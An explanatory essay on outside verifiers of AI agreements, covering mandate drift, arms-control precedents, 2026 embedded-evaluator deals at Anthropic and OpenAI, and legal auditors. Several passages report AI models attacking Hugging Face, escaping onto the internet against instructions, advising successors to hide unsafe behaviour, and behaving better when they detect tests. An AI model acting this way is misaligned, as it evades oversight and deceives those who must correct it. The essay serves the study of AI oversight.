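# Third-party verifiers in AI agreements and how their mandates drift

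## Verifiers, their mandates and the ways mandates change

A verifier is a person or body that gathers evidence on whether the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised. A third-party verifier is neither a party to the agreement nor a party's employee. Governments have relied on verifiers for decades to monitor missiles, nuclear reactors and chemical plants. Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), which range from companies' voluntary pledges to draft treaties, now give similar work to outside auditors, inspectors and bodies that would monitor compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the calculations done on them.

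Each verifier has a mandate, the written terms of its job, but its work often departs from those terms. Inspectors take on new questions, governments deny them access, and politicians use their reports in ways that nobody negotiated. Mandate drift is any such departure of a verifier's work from the terms the parties first agreed to.

### Four tasks under one word

Suppose a sensor picks up a tremor under a desert. Recording the tremor is data collection. Determining that an explosion caused it, rather than an earthquake, is fact-finding. Deciding that the explosion broke a treaty is a judgement on compliance, and cutting off trade with the state responsible is a consequence. People use "verification" for almost any part of this sequence, and failing to specify where an inspector's role ends causes a lot of confusion about what she may do.

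The standard definitions do not settle whether a verifier may judge compliance. In the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a panel of government experts defined verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party complies. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN research institute UNIDIR and the London research centre VERTIC, gives nearly the same definition. But the arms control specialist Edward Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, calls the gathering of data "monitoring" and reserves "verification" for a judgement that governments make at the political level. The UN panel's conclusion is close to his view, since it held that international bodies may have a mandate to verify but that the final assessment of compliance belongs to states. It is safest to say that a verifier gathers evidence and may also judge compliance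 if its mandate allows.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, assigns monitoring and responses to possible non-compliance to separate organs. Under the treaty text (CTBTO, 2023), a Technical Secretariat runs the monitoring network and analyses the readings, and its staff may not take instructions from any government. An Executive Council of 51 states takes up concerns about possible non-compliance and can ask a state to fix the problem by a set date. If that fails, the Council can refer the matter to the Conference of all the parties, which can take measures.

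Inspectors under the treaties between Washington and Moscow had even less discretion. Ifft explains that they could record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", which made inspections less confrontational and allowed for evidence that the team never saw but that a sound judgement may need. The two governments then debated the matter in private commissions. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found that these talks resolved many technical issues, but that success with compliance concerns often depended on politics.

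In practice, finding facts is hard to separate from judging. Ifft asks how a state such as Bolivia could assess technical claims about Iran's nuclear activities for itself. It largely can't, so it relies on the verifying organisation, and an organisation whose findings every state adopts comes close to judging. Deciding on consequences is easier to keep separate. In 2003 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but the Council had taken no action when Ifft wrote.

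### What a mandate contains

An invented agreement will serve as an example. Two states, A and B, promise not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). Each declares its large data centres, and a new body, the Counting Office, counts the chips there. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through a similar possible deal, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and a jointly governed technical secretariat checks the records.

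A mandate has six parts, and A and B fill them in as follows.

| Part | What it settles | Terms for the Counting Office |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the verifier checks | The number and type of AI chips at each declared data centre, set against the state's own declaration |
| Access | Where it may go, and when | Server halls and loading bays of declared sites, twice a year, at three days' notice; no offices and no undeclared sites |
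| Methods | Which tools and questions it may use | Counting racks, reading serial numbers, fixing seals; no copying of computer logs and no interviews with researchers |
| Reporting | Who receives the findings | A full report to both governments, and one public total a year, from which the inspected state may strike the locations of sites |
| Duration | How long the job lasts | Five years, after which it lapses unless both states renew it (a sunset clause) |
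| Consequences | What follows from a finding | The Office records a discrepancy; a joint commission of the two governments decides what it means and what to do |

Under these terms, the Office can count every chip correctly and still not know whether A has kept its promise, because A and B have capped total computation and a chip count limits only its speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, distinguishes compute thresholds based on a total (FLOP) from those based on processing speed (FLOP per second). Suppose a site holds 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The site can then perform at most 10²⁰ operations a second, and at that speed it reaches the cap after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Real training runs get less than full speed out of their chips, so they would take longer.

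Real mandates are much more detailed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors have unimpeded access to the site and choose which items to examine, but they may bring only approved equipment and may not operate the plant themselves. If the host objects that an interview question is irrelevant and the team leader insists on it, the team submits the question to the host in writing. Each team also carries an inspection mandate from the organisation's Director-General, which the annex forbids it to exceed. Many treaties add managed access, rules that let inspectors determine compliance while the host protects unrelated secrets. UNIDIR and VERTIC give the examples of covering equipment with shrouds and switching off computers during a visit, and a data centre could do either.

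*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is at the other extreme. Under this draft treaty, inspectors would continuously verify how chips at declared clusters are used. Its technical body could rerun declared workloads to check the declarations, and could restrict the connections between chips. If the body found that its methods no longer gave enough assurance, the owners would have to power off the hardware. The body's view of its own methods would thus be enough to trigger a severe consequence, and A and B have taken care to prevent this.

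The Counting Office's terms don't include a right of reply. Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi coded 128 arms control agreements for *Who watches the watchers*, a hackathon project written up on the Effective Altruism Forum. Powers to inspect and the burden of compliance tended to rise together, but the inspected party's means of contesting a finding did not increase as much. The coding was quick and shouldn't carry much weight, but it could prompt a drafter to ask how A would dispute a wrong count.

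### How a mandate drifts

Most people think of mandate drift as expansion. In the agreement's third year, the Office finds 100,000 chips at a site in A, exactly as declared. B asks whether the site has passed the cap. The inspectors can't tell, so they ask for electricity records and then for logs of the jobs that ran. In the logs they find two training runs of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, both under the cap. They then need to know whether the runs produced two models or one model in two halves, so they read A's research plans. Each of these questions is reasonable, but a year later the Office has gone from counting chips to giving opinions on which lines of research look dangerous.

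A verifier checking compliance with a compute cap would face real pressure to expand its mandate. Daley points out that more efficient algorithms change how much capability a given amount of compute produces, so a training run under the cap could produce the result the cap was meant to prevent. New capabilities can also come from letting a finished model compute for longer when it answers, without a new training run. Rival theories of how agents behave differ on whether verifiers also grow for reasons of their own.

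Mandates can contract as well. B announces that one server hall now does military work and closes it to inspectors, or it removes so much from the public total that the number is meaningless. A state can also narrow a mandate without changing its wording, by refusing inspectors one after another or by paying its dues late. Treaty drafters have anticipated both of these tactics. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state object to an inspector at any time, unless the inspector is on the team for an inspection already announced to it. If refusals hamper the work, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council. Under the test-ban treaty, a state loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' contributions.

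Political entanglement is the use of a verifier, or of its findings, for ends other than checking the agreement. For example, if A votes in November and the Office's yearly report is due in December, A's government may press the Office to publish in October because it expects a good result. Even if the report comes out on time, a candidate in A may quote its finding that 300 chips were missing from a site in B but leave out the footnote saying they were away for repair. In the second case, the findings are misused even though the inspectors have done nothing wrong and the mandate's wording has not changed. Inspected states can misuse verification too. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a cheating state may use the verification system to claim a "clean bill of health".

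Changes to a mandate also differ in whether anybody approved them. If A and B sign a protocol that lets inspectors read electricity meters, they have authorised a broader mandate. An inspector who starts copying logs because a friendly site manager lets her has no approval from anyone with the power to give it. Many cases would fall in between, as when the copying goes on for two years and both governments know but neither objects.

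Treaties can leave considerable room for a verifier's mandate to grow with authorisation. The test-ban Secretariat carries out the tasks that the treaty gives it, plus any that the Conference or the Executive Council delegates to it in accordance with the treaty. It may also rewrite its own operational manuals if the Council approves. The more loosely a mandate is first worded, the less can count as exceeding it. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, moving from monitoring chips to having them switched off would not breach the verifier's mandate.

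Drift is not harmful in itself. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that parties that have come to trust each other may apply their inspection rules less strictly, which is a healthy contraction of the mandate. Granting the Counting Office's request for electricity records would fix a real defect in its terms. A mandate that never changed could be worse than one that did, especially for AI. Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A fair test of any change is whether the parties still get a reliable answer to the question they agreed to ask, without revealing more than they were willing to reveal. Checking electricity records probably passes this test, but giving opinions on dangerous research does not, because A and B never asked the verifier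 about that.

### Who usually verifies

The most convenient figures on who verifies agreements come from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, whose database covers arms control agreements since 1817, according to its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. Teams at a two-day online research sprint of about 60 people in April 2026 produced the following counts. Their results are quick and don't agree on everything. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. Leklem and Maheshwari also give 99 mechanisms for those years, but in 33 agreements. Neither team explains the difference, but it doesn't affect the shares below because they are shares of mechanisms.

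The sprint teams sorted verifiers into three models. In the first, party-on-party verification, the parties inspect each other. In the second, the agreement sets up its own inspection body, and in the third, it borrows inspectors from an existing organisation such as the IAEA. Agreements between two states almost always use party-on-party verification, which Chennery and colleagues found in 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms. For example, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

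So the Counting Office is unusual. Past practice suggests that two states wanting to check each other's chips would send their own people. Shared bodies are rare, though Argentina and Brazil have a joint agency that accounts for their nuclear materials. Doing without one has not meant weak inspection. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), by another team at the sprint, scored agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The three highest scores, from 54 to 59, went to treaties between Washington and Moscow. The team chose the weights itself, so the ranking is rough.

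Multilateral mechanisms divide differently: 53% are party-on-party, 26% use a body that the treaty created and 21% use an outside body. Leklem and Maheshwari offer a practical reason for the difference: two states can manage mutual inspections, but hundreds of inspections are hard to coordinate, and rivals find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. This is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it. They are also biased toward treaties with many kinds of inspection, because each kind is counted separately. And they cover only what negotiators wrote down, so they don't show how any mandate later drifted.

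Institutional bodies, meaning treaty bodies and borrowed inspectors together, account for 21% of all the mechanisms but for 9 of the 13 that provide for challenge verification, which is triggered by a suspicion of cheating. Thirteen cases are few, but they suggest that negotiators turn to outsiders most readily for checks that begin with an accusation. The United Nations panel found that challenge inspections are routine under some agreements, but that states hardly ever request them under others.

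## The outside verifiers that AI commitments have created so far

The Counting Office would check one number for two governments. Existing outside verifiers of AI have vaguer jobs and weaker backing. Most are small research groups that contract with a company to study how its models behave, and most of their current mandates date from the autumn of 2026.

### Two promises in September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, published an essay calling on companies to pace the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI. The first step he proposed was to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access similar to that of its staff. Anthropic committed to this step, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, pledged to match it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry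 it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

Both men were writing after an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site, and that two later invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More time on site would have improved the investigation.

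Outside testing before 2026 was even narrower. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with testers. Testers had to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, anything testers discovered by using them, and the terms of the contract. Testers who thought they had too little access to support a conclusion therefore could not freely explain what access they had been given. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors regardless of their findings, and some declined.

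Neither September promise was a mandate in the sense used here. "Employee-like access" covers one of the six parts, and only loosely, because employees' access varies widely, from a receptionist's to a security engineer's. Apollo Research, a London group that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, warned more generally in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations might achieve little without enough access, enough resources and some influence on real decisions.

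### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control, which the National Law Review sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
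2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection actually operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports of both the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

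The outside auditor examines the company's controls rather than its models. Financial auditors often work this way, and it keeps the job manageable. But an auditor could truthfully report that every control works while a model does something dangerous that no control was designed to detect.

The Accord leaves most of the rest of the mandate undefined. It sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence, no methods and no duty to publish what they find. It gives the government no role in choosing them and doesn't specify what the board committee must do about a serious problem. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, no penalties and no agency to supervise it. The signatories left open the option of writing the four steps into law later.

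Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. According to the White House statement that CNA reported, the companies agreed at the meeting to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and are to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by the same day. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

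Oddly, the auditor arrives a month before the standards it would audit against. It may wait for them, or it may help write them and then assess its own work. The White House statement also describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which is broader than testing whether controls work. That could be loose drafting, but two companies could now hire auditors for quite different jobs and both claim to have kept their word. A committee of the company's own board will review whether the company has complied. Inspectors didn't make that judgement under the treaties between Washington and Moscow either, but there the other side took part in making it.

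### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The company reasoned that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and share their evidence and conclusions with the public. Anthropic also requires its evaluators to be independent, so they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

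Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the practical terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It does have a redaction right, which lets an inspected party remove material from a verifier's published report, but the right covers only narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly question a redaction if it doesn't reveal what was removed.

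For example, if METR concluded that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems was unreliable, and its best evidence described a secret training method, Anthropic could strike the description. METR could still publish the conclusion and tell readers that part of the evidence had been redacted and that it considered the redaction unjustified. Readers would still have to trust METR about the evidence they couldn't see.

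It is less clear how the excluded categories apply. Reuters reports that METR can't see information in them, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists the same three as things Anthropic may remove from a publication. Both may be true, but the difference matters most for architecture, because some designs could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out. An evaluator would need to know that to judge whether monitors can catch bad behaviour. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this is a recurring sticking point, because information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

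METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- At the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may contest in public.
- At the top tier, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those at the middle tier.

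SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio's current publication rights are about the same as those OpenAI's testers had in 2025. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

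These terms came out of negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published a proposal in which it asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about access limits and redactions. Anthropic's terms meet at least some of these requests, and the company is encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making models behave as their developers intend.

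Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the working setup, such as the desks and laptops, better than the authority behind it. Regulators send examiners without needing the bank's consent, whereas Anthropic chose METR and drew up the tiers itself.

### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may get model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at stages of its training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. OpenAI negotiated different terms with each organisation, so each has its own mandate.

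**Apollo Research** has the most precisely defined object. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of its successors. OpenAI had already seen something close to this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions its finding that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began during training to leave instructions for future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, lists four claims for Apollo to assess:

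1. Training gave the models no incentive to engage in subversion.
2. Even strong tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) fail to bring it out.
3. No model has tried it while in use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model did try it, an observer could detect the reasoning that led there.

Nothing else in the AI agreements so far resembles arms control as closely. The inspected party declares something and the verifier tries to confirm or refute it, as inspectors do with a declared stock of missiles. The first three claims are negatives, however. If OpenAI's monitors have seen no subversion during internal use, that is good evidence for the third claim only if the fourth is true, because undetectable reasoning would leave an equally clean record.

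Apollo may examine only the agreed claims, for specific models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not to avoid looking bad. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If a paragraph contains both a bad result and a real trade secret, a company will want to redact it both to hide the result and to protect the secret, so Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is important. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot.

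OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an approved engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week in August, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

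There is a decent argument for the attestation rule, since one engineer's recollection may be wrong and errors are hard to retract once a report is published. The rule about unapproved staff is harder to defend, because an employee who wants to report a problem wouldn't want the company told first. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who argues that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". She also points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff talk to each other. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet approved, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

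**METR** has a narrower mandate at OpenAI but more freedom within it. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run, subject to "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". It can sample checkpoints and read the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of that monitoring. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which Mother Jones noticed, that the alignment assessment would be less expansive than METR's own October proposal. METR had written that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The nonprofit has a much broader mandate at Anthropic, where it covers risks, incidents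 and practices in general, than at OpenAI, where it begins with one training run.

**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most useful detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which are meant to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted). They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, along with the models' raw written reasoning and many transcripts. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

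Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI may see the text in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. Transluce would therefore have to leave a serious flaw in an unreleased model out of the public report, but the complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. Of all the announced terms, these come closest to the Accord's fourth layer, in which a board committee hears from the outside auditor. Transluce's published terms don't oblige the committee to act on what it hears.

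**Goodfire** is barely a verifier. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and they will use the company's software to monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, rightly thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company improve its product is different from checking whether the company has kept a promise.

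Mother Jones thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, so one might discount its view. Transluce is harder to discount because it agreed to the terms, and it states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In OpenAI's defence, the programme is a pilot. OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time, and Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access. Mowshowitz finds it telling that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI presenting the assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord. The Accord asks for so little access that almost any contract would satisfy it. The commitment shrank between the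 promise and the contract, before any assessor had started work.

### Auditors created by law

Legislators have begun to create AI auditors too, and some of their designs don't let the company choose its auditor. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie chatbots. The Commission can do this if the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and they must be independent of AI providers. It can also request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

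Each request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, so every evaluation has its own small written mandate, much like the one a chemical weapons inspection team carries. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also judge the results and order the company to take action. The Act therefore gives one institution powers that the test-ban treaty divides between a secretariat and the states. This makes the Commission a stronger verifier than METR or Apollo, but it also gives foreign companies and governments more reason to question its neutrality.

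The EU also has a code of practice for these models, under which companies give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. That could mean anything from putting questions to a finished model to examining its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A company and an evaluator could both read the code in good faith and reach very different views of the evaluator's mandate.

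American states have taken other routes. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, a regular cycle that neither the Accord nor OpenAI's pilots have. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI developers, for renewable terms of three years. Certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The Attorney General could have revoked the designation of an organisation that lost its independence from the industry. But developers would still have picked their certifier from the approved list, and an organisation that depends on certification for its income might not want a reputation for strictness. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before auditing AI systems, and would have let members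 of the public report them for misconduct.

### Who picks, who pays and who can end the job

The table compares the mandates with the fullest published terms, along with the Accord's auditor and the Commission's experts.

| Verifier | What it checks | Access and term | Reporting | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor under the Accord | Whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work | Access unspecified; hired by 31 December 2026 | To a committee of the company's board; no duty to publish | The company |
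| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with roughly the access of internal risk teams | Publishes without a veto; may contest redactions publicly | The company |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope | Needs approval to publish | The company |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Six staff for four months; agreed models, periods and employees | Two public reports, subject to redaction and the attestation rule | The company |
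| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks; a handful of models | Public report without internal-only models; full version to a board committee | The company, which also approves individual staff |
| Experts under the EU AI Act | Compliance or systemic risk | Programming interface or other means, including source code | To the Commission | The Commission |

Most of the weaknesses appear in the table's last column. Every verifier in the table except the Commission's experts works at the invitation of the party it checks. OpenAI also reviews each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Those are sensible grounds, and governments refuse inspectors on vaguer ones. But under the chemical weapons treaty, the Director-General can take obstructive refusals to an outside council, whereas Transluce can appeal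 no further than a committee of OpenAI's own foundation.

Payment is a smaller problem than one might expect. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, for projects that include risk assessments and incident investigations, so it can afford to lose a client.

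Access is harder to replace than money, since no grant can buy an evaluator six desks inside Anthropic. A company that dislikes a report can let a pilot lapse or leave the evaluator at a lower tier of access without dismissing anyone. SecureBio is waiting to hear whether its rights will grow, and Transluce has yet to settle the details of its 2027 assessment. That uncertainty could affect how either one words a criticism, even if both are honest. Anthropic's terms give METR valuable protection against a veto on this year's report, but that protection doesn't guarantee METR the access it would need to write another one next year.

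The companies also have a legitimate worry that a verifier can leak their secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information in either case. A nonprofit that holds the secrets of several rival AI companies is an attractive target, and it becomes more attractive as its access grows. This risk helps explain why OpenAI wants assessors to work on site and on OpenAI's devices, but it doesn't justify banning them from talking to unapproved colleagues.

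## The view that AI verifiers need broad access and discretion

Under the contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in the autumn of 2026, the company largely decides where an outside evaluator may look. Some researchers think this defeats the purpose. They want verifiers to have broad access, so they can see most of what an AI company does, and broad discretion, so they can choose what to investigate.

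Proponents worry that nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI company might break a promise, so a verifier limited to a list will miss the rest. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for outsiders to assess a company's training, deployment and oversight practices as well as its models, and to investigate significant incidents of real-world harm.

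### Inspecting the whole laboratory

The boldest proposal concerns a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Sceptics think such a deal would have to wait for better monitoring technology. Neither government would accept devices that leaked its companies' secrets, and the devices that protect secrets are not yet secure against a state that wants to cheat. It could fake the record of what its chips were doing by extracting a chip's secret keys or flipping bits in the chip with a laser.

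Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, reply in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the two countries could send people instead. Under whole-lab inspection, the United States and China would each have inspectors working on site at the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read staff messages, work logs, code and compute telemetry (the running record of what the chips are doing), but they couldn't change any of it. Choussat and Khoja describe this as "the visibility of a CISO without requiring the powers of an operator" (a CISO is the executive in charge of a company's information security).

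They also expect it to be cheap to set up. They write that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of their experiments. Giving inspectors access would mostly mean creating read-only accounts for them. The inspectors could then question staff and examine the hardware by hand.

These inspectors could check rules that the Counting Office couldn't. If A and B had banned autonomous AI research, for example, a count of the chips wouldn't show whether they were being used to answer customers' questions or to run AI agents that design the next model with little human involvement. A whole-lab inspector would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they were research into more capable models. She could also check how long agents had worked without supervision, how much compute the company had spent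 on running models internally, and whether a person or an AI had started each training run.

An inspector could also check limits on post-training, the training that follows a model's first large run and often teaches it particular skills. Choussat and Khoja suggest that governments could permit only certain kinds, such as safety training or narrow work on medicine, and that inspectors could look at the training data to see which skills a company was trying to improve. They also suggest rules that some data centres may only run finished models and that companies must have switches to shut an AI system down quickly.

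These rules are more useful than a cap on chips, but checking them takes judgement. Making training more stable, for example, may improve both a model's safety and its capabilities, and someone has to decide which kind of research that is. Leklem and Maheshwari illustrate the difficulty by comparing AI with chemical weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector only needs to find out whether it is there. But a cluster of chips can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon, so the inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A verifier with broad access to an AI company therefore tends to have broad discretion too.

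Choussat and Khoja's main precedent is weaker on this point than they suggest. They note that American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand. This shows that rivals can open very secret places to each other. But those inspectors came to count specified objects and couldn't record a violation, so they are a better model for the Counting Office than for a team that reads a company's messages.

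Whole-lab inspection also can't reveal an undeclared laboratory, so even the broadest proposal depends on counting chips. Choussat and Khoja would have chipmakers hand over their production and sales records. These would be compared with the chips at declared projects, with satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution.

### What tests of a finished model miss

Apollo Research argues for deep access on different grounds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often received only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. The paper gives three reasons why this access comes too late and is too limited.

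One is that companies use their models internally, often long before releasing them. A misaligned model could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo Research has also pointed out that internal models may have weaker safety constraints than public ones, and permission to modify code and execute commands. Events in July 2026 fit this worry. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed two incidents within days of each other, both involving models the public never had. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

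Another reason is that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. A test of the model can't show that the company monitors only some of the model's uses, or that its staff respond slowly to alarms.

The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to behave better in the test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would turn against its developers, and her test exposes half of such models when they don't recognise it. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 5%. But if such models recognise the test nine times out of ten, and behave well whenever they do, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

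Apollo is plainly right that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. But an embedded evaluator might not have caught it either, since OpenAI's own employees had employee-level access and didn't prevent the attack. Apollo also stands to gain work if companies accept its argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

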